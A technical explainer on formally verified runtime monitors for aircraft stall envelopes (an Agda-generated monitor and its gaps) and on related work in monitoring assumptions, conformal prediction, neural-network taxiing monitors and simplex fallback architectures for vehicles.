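No later publication appears to report the coverage or error of a stall envelope for another wing, a rotorcraft or an aircraft in flight. In December 2024, Zhou and colleagues still listed safety envelopes and flight tests under "Current & Future Steps".

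## Generating a monitor from the formal proof

An aircraft can use an envelope only if an onboard program, the monitor, checks each new reading against it, and that program may contain mistakes. If a programmer types μ + σ where the definition has μ + zσ, the monitor still runs, but it checks readings against a different envelope. To prevent this, the Rensselaer group writes the envelope as a program in Agda, proves that the program matches the mathematical definition, and uses Agda to generate the core of the monitor.

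In 2019, Breese and colleagues proposed that engineers describe the safe subset once, in a small language that a proof assistant can reason about and a code generator can turn into a monitor. Because the proof and the monitor share this description, they can't become inconsistent with each other.

### From definition to running program

Agda is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In Agda, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so the type checker that rejects a program for adding a number to a word also rejects a faulty proof. The proof assistants HOL and Isabelle have much larger libraries of proved probability theory, but Cruz-Camacho and colleagues point out that turning Agda code into an executable takes very little extra work.

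The path to a running monitor has five steps:

1. Write the definitions in Agda as functions that compute an answer.
2. Prove in Agda that the answers match the mathematical definitions.
3. Have Agda translate the functions into Haskell, a general-purpose programming language.
4. Write a wrapper in Haskell that supplies the fitted means and standard deviations and passes each incoming number to the generated function.
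5. Compile everything into an executable, which reads a stream of signal energies and prints true or false for each.

Agda generates 1,160 lines of Haskell from 980 lines of definitions and proofs. The group calls the generated code "frankly obscure". In 2020 Cruz-Camacho and colleagues reported 760 lines of Agda, 130 lines of handwritten Haskell and also 1,160 lines of generated Haskell, so most of the Agda they added later probably contributes no code to the monitor.

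### The definition of z-predictability

A reading is z-predictable if it lies within z standard deviations of the mean of at least one flight state. The Agda definition has four lines, and the first two deal with a single flight state.

`inside : NormalDist → ℝ → ℝ → Bool`

This line gives the type of `inside`, a function that takes a normal distribution and two real numbers, z and the reading x, and returns true or false.

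`inside nd z x = ((μ - z * σ) <b x) ∧ (x <b (μ + z * σ))`

Here `nd` is the distribution, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. The symbol `<b` is a "less than" that returns true or false, and `∧` means "and". The function returns true if x lies strictly between the two ends of the interval.

`z-predictable : Model → ℝ → ℝ → ℝ × Bool`

The main function takes a whole model instead of one distribution. It returns a pair, the reading itself and a verdict.

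`z-predictable M z x = ⟨ x , any (λ nd → inside nd z x) dists ⟩`

In this line, `dists` stands for a longer expression that extracts the normal distribution from each of the model's flight states, without the stall label. The part that starts with `λ` is an anonymous function that applies `inside` to one distribution. `any` returns true if this function returns true for at least one distribution in the list.

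In the earlier two-state example with z = 3, a reading of 4 is outside the first interval (−3 to 3) but inside the second (−1.2 to 7.2), so the function returns ⟨4, true⟩. A reading of 10 is outside both, so the function returns ⟨10, false⟩.

### The four theorems

In plain words, the four theorems of the 2023 paper are:

1. With one sensor, the general test based on Mahalanobis distance is the same as the test of whether x lies in the interval from μ − zσ to μ + zσ.
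2. A reading is z-predictable exactly when it falls in the interval of at least one flight state.
3. With one sensor, the classifier gives a label instead of "uncertain" exactly when that label has a probability of at least τ.
4. A reading is in the envelope exactly when it is z-predictable and its classification is τ-confident.

The second is the one that matters for the monitor. In Agda, it does more than repeat the definition, because it connects a program that returns true or false to the mathematical statement that some flight state with a suitable interval exists. If the program returns true, the proof produces the flight state and evidence that x lies in its interval. Conversely, if such a flight state exists, the program must return true. Agda would reject this proof from the programmer who typed μ + σ.

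The four theorems prove that the implementation matches its definition, but they contain no information about the wing. They hold for every model M, so they would still be true if someone loaded random numbers or the means from a different wing.

The theorems wouldn't expose every coding mistake, either. If the formula for the bell curve lacked the square in its exponent, the probability of stall would be wrong, but the third theorem would still hold because it compares τ with whatever probability the program calculates.

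### What the monitor reports

The group's generated monitor checks only z-predictability. The Agda code also defines τ-confidence and the full envelope, but the file connecting it to Haskell exports only the z-predictability test, in one version for single readings and another for batches.

The monitor can therefore flag a strange reading but can't warn of a stall. In the two-state example with τ = 0.9, the readings 0, 1 and 4 count as "no stall", "uncertain" and "stall", and the monitor prints true for all three. It reports only one property, whereas Breese and colleagues wanted monitors to show every verified property that currently holds.

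### What has no proof behind it

Several parts of the chain have to be trusted:

- The facts about real numbers. The Agda code doesn't construct the real numbers but postulates them, along with a list of facts such as m + n = n + m. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues call this a top-down method and say it let them formalise more complex structures in limited time.
- The facts about probability. The probability file is a skeleton with gaps where proofs should be, for instance that a density is never negative. An option at the top of the file makes Agda tolerate the gaps. The proof of the third theorem also assumes, without deriving it, that the calculated probability lies between 0 and 1.
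- The tools. These include Agda's own checker, its translation into Haskell, the Haskell compiler and the processor.
- The wrapper. If it swapped the columns of means and standard deviations, the state with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.4 would become one with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 3. Its interval would run from −7.6 to 10.4, and the monitor would accept a reading of 10.
- The signal processing. The monitor receives signal energies, so other software has to calculate them from the voltage exactly as the group did for its model.
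- Floating-point numbers, which stand in for real ones.

The group's plots show how easily the signal processing could go wrong. The 2020 and 2023 papers both label the axis in volts squared times seconds, but at 6 m/s the energies reach the hundreds in the 2020 paper and only about 2 in the 2023 paper. One paper may add up the squared samples while the other integrates over time. If a monitor combined energies on one scale with a model on the other, it would reject almost everything or accept the wrong readings, even though the theorems would still be true.

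The project's build instructions run Agda on the file that connects to Haskell, and that file doesn't import the one with the proofs. A programmer could therefore break a theorem and still build the monitor without an error message, and nobody would notice unless they checked the proofs separately. The listing in the supplement also can't be the exact text that Agda accepted, because its proof of the fourth theorem refers to a `theorem1←` that the listing never defines. The name is probably left over from the 2020 numbering.

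### A false assumption

Two of the postulated facts about real numbers are false as written. A comment in the code calls the group they belong to "Dangerous definitions, but necessary!" One of them allows a proof to replace m/n < o with m < o·n for any n, but this is valid only if n is positive. With m = 1, n = −1 and o = 0, the first inequality is true (−1 < 0) and the second is false (1 < 0). The other postulate has the same defect, with the division on the right of the inequality.

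The proof of the first theorem uses both facts with n = σ. The code's definition of a normal distribution doesn't require σ to be positive, because the line for that condition is commented out. Agda therefore accepts a version of the theorem that fails when σ is negative. For example, if μ = 0, σ = −1 and z = 3, a reading of 0 passes the distance test, but the interval runs from 3 to −3 and is empty.

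Standard deviations are never negative, so the error doesn't affect the theorem as printed in the paper, and the monitor doesn't rely on that theorem. Restoring the condition on σ and adding a condition to the two postulates would probably repair the code. But Agda was working correctly when it accepted the false statement, because it takes postulates as given. A library that builds the real numbers from simpler definitions, as HOL and Isabelle have, would not have allowed these two postulates.

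### How rounding can change the verdict

The monitor uses double-precision floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. A comment in the Agda code calls this substitution "wrong, really wrong, but useful".

For a flight state with μ = 0.4, σ = 0.1 and z = 3, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.7. Because the inequality is strict, a reading of exactly 0.1 is outside the interval. But the computer rounds 3 × 0.1 to 0.30000000000000004 and subtracts this from 0.4 to get 0.09999999999999998. This lower bound is less than 0.1, so the monitor prints true where the definition requires false.

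The rounding error here is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, while a mean fitted to ninety readings is uncertain by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.01 in this case. For z-predictability, then, rounding hardly affects the aircraft. But because of rounding, the second theorem is not strictly true of the program that runs, and someone has to work out how large the discrepancy can get in each calculation.

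A safety margin would make the error harmless. In this example, two roundings can move the lower boundary by at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the monitor moves both ends of the interval inwards by 10⁻¹⁵, it rejects the reading of 0.1. It also rejects a few readings that are barely inside the interval, but any reading it accepts is z-predictable, which is what matters for safety.

Interval arithmetic calculates the margin automatically. The program stores each quantity as a lower and an upper bound and rounds them outwards after every operation. It computes that 3 × 0.1 is between 0.29999999999999998 and 0.30000000000000005, and that the boundary is between about 0.09999999999999998 and 0.10000000000000003. The reading of 0.1 falls between these bounds, so the program can't determine which side of the boundary it is on and treats it as outside. This takes roughly twice the computation, but nobody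 has to derive a margin by hand for each formula.

For z-predictability, the program could avoid rounding. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, and the test only multiplies, adds, subtracts and compares, so Haskell's built-in exact fractions would be enough. τ-confidence is harder because the bell curve needs the exponential function. More than about 39 standard deviations from a mean, the curve is so low that the computer rounds its height to zero. If this happens for every flight state, the probability of stall becomes zero divided by zero. The Agda classifier returns "uncertain" when it has no probability to work with, and z-predictability would exclude such a reading anyway.

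In 2020 the group listed computable real-number arithmetic as future work, and in 2023 it listed finding all the sources of numerical instability. Computable arithmetic calculates as many digits as a comparison needs, but if two numbers are equal, as at the boundary in this example, the program may go on calculating digits forever.

### The C monitor of 2019

The group's first monitor was a C program, apparently written by hand, that tested whether a state belonged to the safe subset of 2019. Breese and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for the intervals and standard statistical tests to check whether the training data were normally distributed.

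This C monitor checked all the conditions of its envelope, including one about the training data, whereas the generated monitor checks only half of a later envelope. But no proof connected the C code to the definition. C has a practical advantage in flight because a C program can reserve all its memory in advance, while a Haskell program reclaims memory as it runs, which can cause pauses. The group's theorems don't cover how long the monitor takes to respond.

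### Copilot

Copilot, which a branch of NASA's Langley Research Center uses to monitor drone test flights, generates C from a description that is much easier to read. Engineers write a monitor in a small language embedded in Haskell, in which every quantity is a stream of values over time (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*). An example on Copilot's website converts a sensor's byte into degrees Celsius, then calls one function when the temperature is below 18 °C and another when it is above 21 °C.

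Scott and colleagues have presented the Copilot Verifier, which checks the C that Copilot generates against the original description. According to the Hackage page for *copilot-verifier* 4.6, it simulates the C program with symbols in place of particular numbers, derives logical conditions that would guarantee a match, and passes them to automatic solvers. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues' earlier statement that Copilot did not yet incorporate formal verification is therefore out of date.

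The underlying method is called bisimulation. Suppose a monitor counts strange readings in a row and raises an alarm at three. The description keeps the count in a stream, and the C program keeps it in a variable. The verifier has to show that the two counts start out equal, and that if they are equal before any reading, they are equal after it and both programs raise the same alarms. By induction, the programs then agree after every reading.

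Scott and Perez's extended report, *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (July 2026), adds that the description and the C code also fail identically. The translation therefore introduces no new crashes, but if the description divides by zero for some reading, so does the C program.

Copilot's proof covers a different step from the group's. The group's Agda proof connects the mathematical definition to a program, but the translation of that program has to be trusted. The Copilot Verifier checks the translation from the description to C code every time someone generates a monitor, but if an engineer types μ + σ into the description by mistake, the C code will contain the same mistake. The website's example also describes the temperature as a floating-point number, so checking the C code against the description doesn't account for the difference between floating-point and real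 numbers.

Copilot is also in active use and development, which makes it a more practical starting point for an aircraft. NASA's Ogma tool builds complete monitoring applications around it. In January, Perez and Goodloe (2026) released version 1.12.0 of *ogma-language-copilot*, the library that reads and writes Copilot code.

### ModelPlex and VeriPhy

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, generates monitors from a proof about how a machine moves. Engineers describe the machine and its controller with equations and prove, for example, that a car never hits an obstacle. ModelPlex then derives a formula that compares successive measurements, and proves that the model allows any step that satisfies the formula.

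If the car's model limits acceleration to between −5 and 2 m/s², the speed can rise by at most 0.2 m/s in a tenth of a second. A measured jump from 10 to 10.4 m/s in that time violates the formula, so either the car or a sensor doesn't match the model, and the safety proof no longer applies. The stall monitor has no comparable check, because it evaluates each reading (or batch) without a model of how the wing gets from one flight state to the next.

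VeriPhy (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs to machine code. It replaces real numbers with interval arithmetic on the processor's integers and proves that the monitor accepts a step only if the real-number formula is true. If the intervals are too wide to tell whether the formula is true, the monitor rejects the step. VeriPhy then uses CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source program. Users must still trust the hardware and the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors, but no longer the rounding or the compiler.

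The Rensselaer group couldn't feed its stall detector directly into VeriPhy, which needs equations of motion and doesn't handle fitted probability distributions. The group could still use VeriPhy's last two steps, interval arithmetic and a verified compiler. Both would be easy to apply to z-predictability, which takes only a few arithmetic operations and two comparisons per flight state.

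## Testing whether the assumptions hold during operation

Even a monitor with no bugs only compares numbers with a definition. A guarantee applies to the aircraft only while the proof's assumptions are true, and a program can check some assumptions much better than others.

### Rushby's case for monitoring assumptions

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) expected violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software, because developers test such software so thoroughly against its requirements that it rarely violates them. He therefore saw little benefit in monitoring low-level requirements, which each software component may still meet while the system as a whole is in trouble. An assumption can be false because of an oversight or unanticipated circumstances. It can also become false over the years, as the surroundings change and the software stays the same.

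He suggests writing the safety argument as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which means that the requirement R follows by proof from the system design S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. This is much like an entry in the list of (A, P) pairs, with each assumption written separately. Once an assumption appears in the theorem, engineers can look for evidence that it is true, work out what could make it false and what would happen then, and sometimes check it while the system runs.

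A violated assumption doesn't always lead to a failure. Rushby notes that the system may not need the assumption for what it is doing at the time. In the earlier averaging example, the average was still within 2° of the true angle even though one sensor was off by 3°.

### What a monitor can check

The stall detector's assumptions differ widely in how well a monitor can check them.

| Assumption | What a monitor can do |
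|---|---|
| The reading is within z standard deviations of some flight state's mean | read it off directly |
| The airspeed is within the range of the recordings | read it off directly, if the airspeed sensor works |
| The signal energies in each flight state are normally distributed | test it statistically |
| The wing still vibrates as it did in the wind tunnel | test it statistically, with extra data |
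| The stall labels are correct | nothing |
| The list of flight states is complete | nothing |

### Ranges and operational design domains

Most assumptions that a program can check directly are ranges. Vehicle makers collect them in an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a function should work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines one for a car that parks itself. The method starts from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, traces the conditions that could contribute to it, and gives each condition a measurable scale. For example, rain is classed as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and the worst class of fog is visibility below 60 metres.

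As the car drives, the current values of the conditions go into a Bayesian network, a model of how the conditions affect each other's probabilities. The network estimates how likely the obstacle detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the limits automatically, with decision trees trained on simulated drives. Their published example shows why someone should check the resulting rules. For a car at 60 km/h in 1 cm of rain per hour, one rule puts the car outside the domain and another puts it inside, with all other conditions the same. In rain above 1.84 cm per hour, the rules put visibility up to 2,615 metres inside the domain and clearer air outside it. This probably reflects the situations in the simulations rather than what the detector can handle.

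The aviation example from Kaakai and colleagues has several nested domains. The machine-learned part of their takeoff function covers altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet, but there are too few recordings from below sea level to train a model there. The model's own domain therefore starts at 0 feet, and the surrounding software has to detect lower altitudes with a single comparison and pass them to another function.

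### Why a normality test can't confirm normality

A normality test measures how far a sample departs from a normal distribution and calculates a p-value, the probability that normally distributed data would depart at least that far. If the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%, the test rejects normality. A high p-value only means that a normal distribution could easily have produced the sample, as could many other distributions.

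Suppose 99% of the readings in a flight state follow a bell curve and 1% are outliers. The chance that a recording of ninety readings contains no outliers is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. Such a recording is an ordinary sample from a bell curve, so nothing in it can reveal the problem. Even a test that caught every outlier, and wrongly rejected 5% of normal samples, would reject only

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 62%

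of the recordings. With one outlier in a thousand readings, it would reject at most 13%. Yet outliers this rare could easily matter to a stall detector with a calculated error of 0.13%.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. Signal energies can't be exactly normal, because they are never negative and a normal distribution gives negative values some probability. With enough data, a good test would reject normality even if the departure were harmless. Engineers need to know whether the departure is small enough to ignore, which a p-value doesn't measure.

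The 2019 envelope is also harder to test because it requires the distribution to be normal in every flight state. If engineers tested each of the 266 states at the 5% level, about 13 would fail even if all were normal, and the chance of all passing would be about one in 840,000. Testing each state at about the 0.02% level would solve this but miss more real departures from normality.

Breese and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the formal assumption and its check and call it an important area for future development. On one slide they require only "(approximate) normality", although the formula requires exact normality.

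Data can confirm a weaker assumption. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality concerns the share of readings below each value. If n readings are independent, the chance that the share in the sample differs from the true share by more than ε, at any value, is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

With ninety readings, this gives 95% confidence that the difference is at most 14 percentage points everywhere. Reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 readings, or five hours in each flight state. A proof that allowed for such a difference would no longer need exact normality, but even one percentage point is large compared with an error of 0.13%.

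### Detecting changed data

A distribution that was normal in the wind tunnel may have changed before the flight, for instance because the glue under a sensor has aged. The 2019 normality tests can't detect this because they use the training data, not the live readings.

Checking individual readings against a range detects small changes slowly. If the mean rises by one standard deviation (σ), only about 2.3% of readings fall outside the 3σ interval, or one every 44 seconds at one reading per second. A healthy wing produces one about every six minutes. Averages are more sensitive because the mean of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of only σ/5. The same rise is then five standard deviations of the mean, and a limit of three standard deviations of the mean would detect it 97.7% of the time.

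But this only works if the monitor gets the wing's angle of attack and airspeed from an independent source. Otherwise, a higher mean could just indicate a larger angle of attack. If an ageing sensor makes every reading slightly too low, the readings may still fit the model well, but for the wrong angle. Statistical tests on the readings would then pass despite the fault.

### Assumptions that no monitor can observe

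Checking the signal energy will not reveal that the airflow simulations gave a flight state the wrong label, or that the wing can stall in an unrecorded way that produces ordinary readings.

Kaakai and colleagues describe two kinds of abnormal data that look normal. An "inlier" is an error that lands inside the domain, such as a scaling mistake that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. An independent altitude source might expose it. "Novelty" data look normal because the domain leaves out a relevant parameter. Their example is a takeoff model that uses altitude and Mach number but not air temperature, so it gives an answer suited to different conditions. Ice would have the same effect on the stall detector.

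Novelty data may be undetectable in operation, because if a program could detect them, the engineers would already have included the missing parameter. The main remedy is to search for relevant parameters during design, although a monitor may detect when the model's output goes out of range.

Rushby describes an incident on a Boeing 777 near Perth on August 1, 2005. A unit that measures the aircraft's motion restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart procedure assumed at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. To check the assumption directly, a program would have had to detect the faulty accelerometers, and Rushby remarks that fault tolerance would be easy if such detection were always feasible.

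One alternative is to record how the software behaves in tests and flag anything different in flight. Nobody has to write down the assumption, but an alarm may only mean that the tests didn't include a harmless situation.

A monitor can also check the safety property itself. On February 8, 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. According to Rushby, the root cause was faulty requirements, so checking the computer against its low-level requirements would not have detected the problem. Checking that the pumps run at least once an hour could have detected it, without anyone having to foresee the fault.

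Something similar might work for the stall detector. A stalled wing loses lift, which affects the aircraft's acceleration. If the detector kept returning "no stall" as the aircraft dropped, a program could report that the label doesn't match the motion, but only after the stall had begun.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose a theorem has k assumptions. Let Fᵢ be the event, with probability δᵢ, that assumption i is false and the monitor doesn't detect it. The property holds if all the assumptions are true, so it can fail without a warning only if at least one of F₁ to Fₖ occurs.

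For two events,

P(F₁ or F₂) = P(F₁) + P(F₂) − P(F₁ and F₂) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂.

Adding the other events one at a time gives

P(the property fails without a warning) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ.

If three assumptions each have a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 3%. That chance is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, if the failures are independent, and 1% if they always occur together. The 3% limit holds however the failures are related, which is useful because one cause, such as ice, can make several assumptions false at once.

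Each δ is the chance that its assumption is false multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses it. If a sensor fails on 2% of flights and the monitor misses half of these failures, δ is 1%. If no monitor can observe an assumption, the chance of a miss is 100%. Suppose this is true of one of the three assumptions, that the stall labels are correct. Better checks might reduce the other two from 1% to 0.1% each, but the total would still be 1.2%. The labels account for 1% of this, and that figure is a judgement, because there is no record of how often similar sets of labels turn out to be wrong.

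The probabilities also have to cover the same period, because a 1% risk per flight is very different from a 1% risk per second. The limit is a percentage of all flights, including those with warnings. If the monitor gives a warning on half of all flights, a failure rate of 3% across all flights could be a rate of 6% among the flights without warnings.

Some guarantees are probabilistic, such as the guarantee that TAP finishes within 5 seconds with at least 98% probability. If the assumptions behind this guarantee fail undetected with a total probability of at most 3%, the chance of a late result without a warning is at most 2% + 3% = 5%. Mistakes in the monitor's code would add another term to this sum.

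### What proofs about autonomous vehicles assume

Proofs about self-driving cars and drones usually cover how the vehicle moves as well as what its software computes. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions that limit such proofs:

- The system has the positions of all relevant objects, at least to within some error.
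- The designers have a complete model of how the vehicle and everyone around it may act.
- The equations of motion are accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions.

They illustrate a proof of this kind with a car that approaches a stop sign. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv),

where m is the position of the sign, x and v are the car's position and speed, A is its maximum acceleration, b is its braking strength and ε is the longest time between decisions. If the car obeys this rule, it provably never passes the sign.

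A car travelling at 10 m/s with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and ε = 0.1 seconds may accelerate if the sign is at least 11.4 metres away, so 12 metres is enough. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 16.7 metres to stop. From 12 metres away, it ends up almost 5 metres past the sign even if it brakes immediately.

Fulton and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions explicitly and checking them continually in operation. But a car can measure its braking strength only when it brakes, and by then it may be too late. A monitor would need an earlier clue, such as a rain sensor's reading, or the car could brake lightly from time to time to test the road.

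The position m is another weak point, because a real car has to find the sign in a camera image. Fulton and colleagues' own system, FOSSIL, locates the important objects by comparing the image with stored pictures. They tested it on the Atari game Road Runner, where the safety rules concern a car and a coyote. They acknowledge that FOSSIL doesn't ensure reliable image matching.

### Monitoring a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft

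Engineers can calculate how wrong a network may be before the whole system becomes unsafe, instead of proving that the network recognises images correctly. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35° of its direction.

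They divide the taxiway into left, middle and right strips, and the heading into left, straight and right. This gives nine possible estimates. They model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states but leave out the network, so that any estimate can follow any other. The calculation has four steps:

1. Mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
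2. Work backwards and mark the states from which no estimate can prevent this.
3. Merge the states that a program can't tell apart from the estimates alone, and mark the merged state if any of its members is marked.
4. Forbid every estimate that leads to a marked state.

The remaining condition is the weakest assumption about the network's estimates that keeps the modelled aircraft safe. The tolerated deviations of the Therac machines are the same idea, applied to a nurse's errors instead of a network's.

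Suppose the aircraft starts in the middle strip, heading straight. The network wrongly places it in the left strip, so the controller turns right, and the aircraft ends up in the right strip, heading right. The next estimate has to make the controller turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates do, and the monitor blocks the other six. The monitor allows the original mistake because the aircraft can still recover from it.

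The monitor stays small even with much narrower strips.

| Strips | States of controller and aircraft | States of the monitor | Time to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 seconds |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 seconds |

A monitor can't measure the network's accuracy because it has no access to the aircraft's true position, but it can easily check whether the network's estimates follow a permitted sequence. In effect, the monitor works out the aircraft's position from the known starting point and the commands since then. The guarantee therefore depends on the starting point and the model of the aircraft's motion. If a gust pushes the aircraft into another strip, the monitor may permit a dangerous estimate or block a correct one.

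To find out how often the monitor would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues also ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded its errors. They report that the network located the aircraft correctly 96.2% of the time when it was in the middle strip, but only 31.9% when it was in the left strip. It recognised a straight heading 67.5% of the time.

With these frequencies, the monitor would block an estimate by the second image in about 7.7% of runs. A wrong heading estimate usually causes an unnecessary turn, and another error then prevents the correction. As runs get longer, the probability of a violation approaches 100%, although it grows much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. In the model, the run ends at the violation and counts as safe. A real aircraft would need a fallback controller or some other way to stop safely.

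*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* takes a more statistical approach to a network for the same task. It combines SYSAI, a framework for statistical analysis, with R2U2, a monitor for probabilities and for properties that unfold over time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability instead of normality, which means that every order of the data is equally likely. Independent readings from the same distribution are exchangeable, whatever its shape.

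Suppose an engineer has N past scores and is about to receive a new one. If all N + 1 are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability that it is no higher than the k-th smallest past score is therefore

k / (N + 1).

A similar calculation gives an interval for the stall detector that doesn't depend on a normal distribution. With 91 past readings from a flight state, a new reading has a 1/92 probability of being below the lowest and the same probability of being above the highest, so it falls between them 97.8% of the time. This is less than the 99.7% for three standard deviations of a normal distribution, but well above the 88.9% that Chebyshev's inequality guarantees. To reach 99.7%, the group would need about 740 readings per flight state, or just over twelve minutes. The interval could replace the one for z-predictability,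 but it doesn't give the probability of stall that τ-confidence needs.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, use the method to warn test pilots. In their simulated manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The aircraft's exact handling is uncertain. The flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor should warn the pilot at least a quarter of a second before that happens.

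One monitor compares an aircraft's predicted state with examples from simulated safe and unsafe flights. The simulations give aircraft random handling characteristics and continue until 50 flights have been unsafe. During operation, a linear model uses three successive measurements to predict the state a quarter of a second ahead. The monitor's score is the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score indicates danger.

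The method scores each unsafe example as if it were new and uses these scores to set the threshold. With 50 unsafe flights and a miss rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest score. A new unsafe flight has at least a 46/51 (90.2%) probability of scoring at or below the threshold, which triggers a warning in time. The lowest miss rate the method can guarantee with 50 unsafe flights is 1/51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing 0.1% would take 999 unsafe flights, which is practical only in simulation.

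Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten different sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 others. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. The monitor also gave fewer false alarms than most alternatives, but a simpler score based on the predicted sideways acceleration did better. The monitor's more general score would be useful where nobody can express the safety limit as a simple formula.

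The guarantee covers only missed warnings, so a monitor that gave a warning on every flight would satisfy it. It also holds only on average over possible sets of simulated flights, so with a limit of 10%, a monitor built from one particular set could easily miss 14%. A quarter of a second is roughly the time a person needs to react to a simple signal, which leaves a pilot little time to act.

Exchangeability is also an assumption about the real aircraft. In the experiment, the test aircraft came from the same distribution as the others, so the assumption was true by design. If a real aircraft handled differently from all the simulated ones, the 10% limit would no longer apply.

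Successive readings from one flight are usually not exchangeable either, because each resembles the one before. Feldman and colleagues avoid this by taking one example from each unsafe flight. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes another solution, for detecting inputs unlike a network's training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. From each new input, the autoencoder generates several random variations that are exchangeable. Reconstruction errors should be larger for unfamiliar inputs, so the method calculates p-values from these errors. As with a normality test, a low p-value is evidence that the data have changed, but a high one doesn't confirm that they are the same.

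## What a system does when it leaves an envelope

The Rensselaer monitor prints true or false for each reading, but the group's theorems don't cover what should happen after a "false". Engineers can add different responses, and each needs its own proof.

| Response | What needs a proof |
|---|---|
| Warn the pilot | The monitor evaluates the envelope's conditions correctly |
| Hand control to a backup program | The backup keeps the aircraft safe from every state in which it may take over |
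| Block individual commands | After every permitted command, at least one safe command remains |

A warning needs the least proof because the pilot has to decide how to respond, but safety then depends on the pilot responding correctly. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter an erroneous MCAS activation. An automatic response also has to be safe when the warning is wrong, and MCAS failed this requirement when faulty sensor data caused it to push the aircraft's nose down.

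### The simplex architecture

The simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller that they can't verify, such as a neural network. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts. An advanced controller normally drives the car. A simpler baseline controller puts safety first, and a decision module switches to it when the situation becomes critical. The safety proof covers the baseline controller, the car's motion and the switching rule. It doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can retrain that controller without a new proof.

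The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 39 metres it hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) calls states from which a collision may be unavoidable "potential collision states" and counts only the remaining collision-free states as safe.

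The switch has to come even earlier if the brakes take time to act. With a half-second delay, the car covers another 10 metres before it starts to slow. A switch at 40 metres then starts the braking at 30 metres, and the car hits the lorry at 10 m/s. The advanced controller might also be accelerating the car during that half-second. At 2 m/s², the car would cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to come at least 54.35 metres from the lorry.

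Eberhart and colleagues take their switching rule from responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formal rules for self-driving cars. It gives the safe distance behind another car as

d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)),

where v is the car's own speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration and b its braking rate. The car ahead has speed w and brakes at c at most. The last term is the distance that car needs to stop. If it is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², this distance is 25 metres, so the safe gap shrinks from 54.35 to 29.35 metres.

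### Layered fallback

The baseline controller's proof also has assumptions, and one of them may fail while that controller is driving. Eberhart and colleagues therefore give the baseline controller a backup. In their example, a car has to change lanes among three other cars and stop at a particular point on the hard shoulder. A pull-over controller guarantees that the car reaches this point without a collision, provided the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, a braking controller takes over, which guarantees only that the car avoids a collision.

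The handover works only if the braking controller's proof applies in the state where the pull-over controller stops. The pull-over controller must therefore always keep the safe distance from the cars ahead, in case one brakes. Before changing lanes, it also needs the safe distance from cars in the lane it is about to enter.

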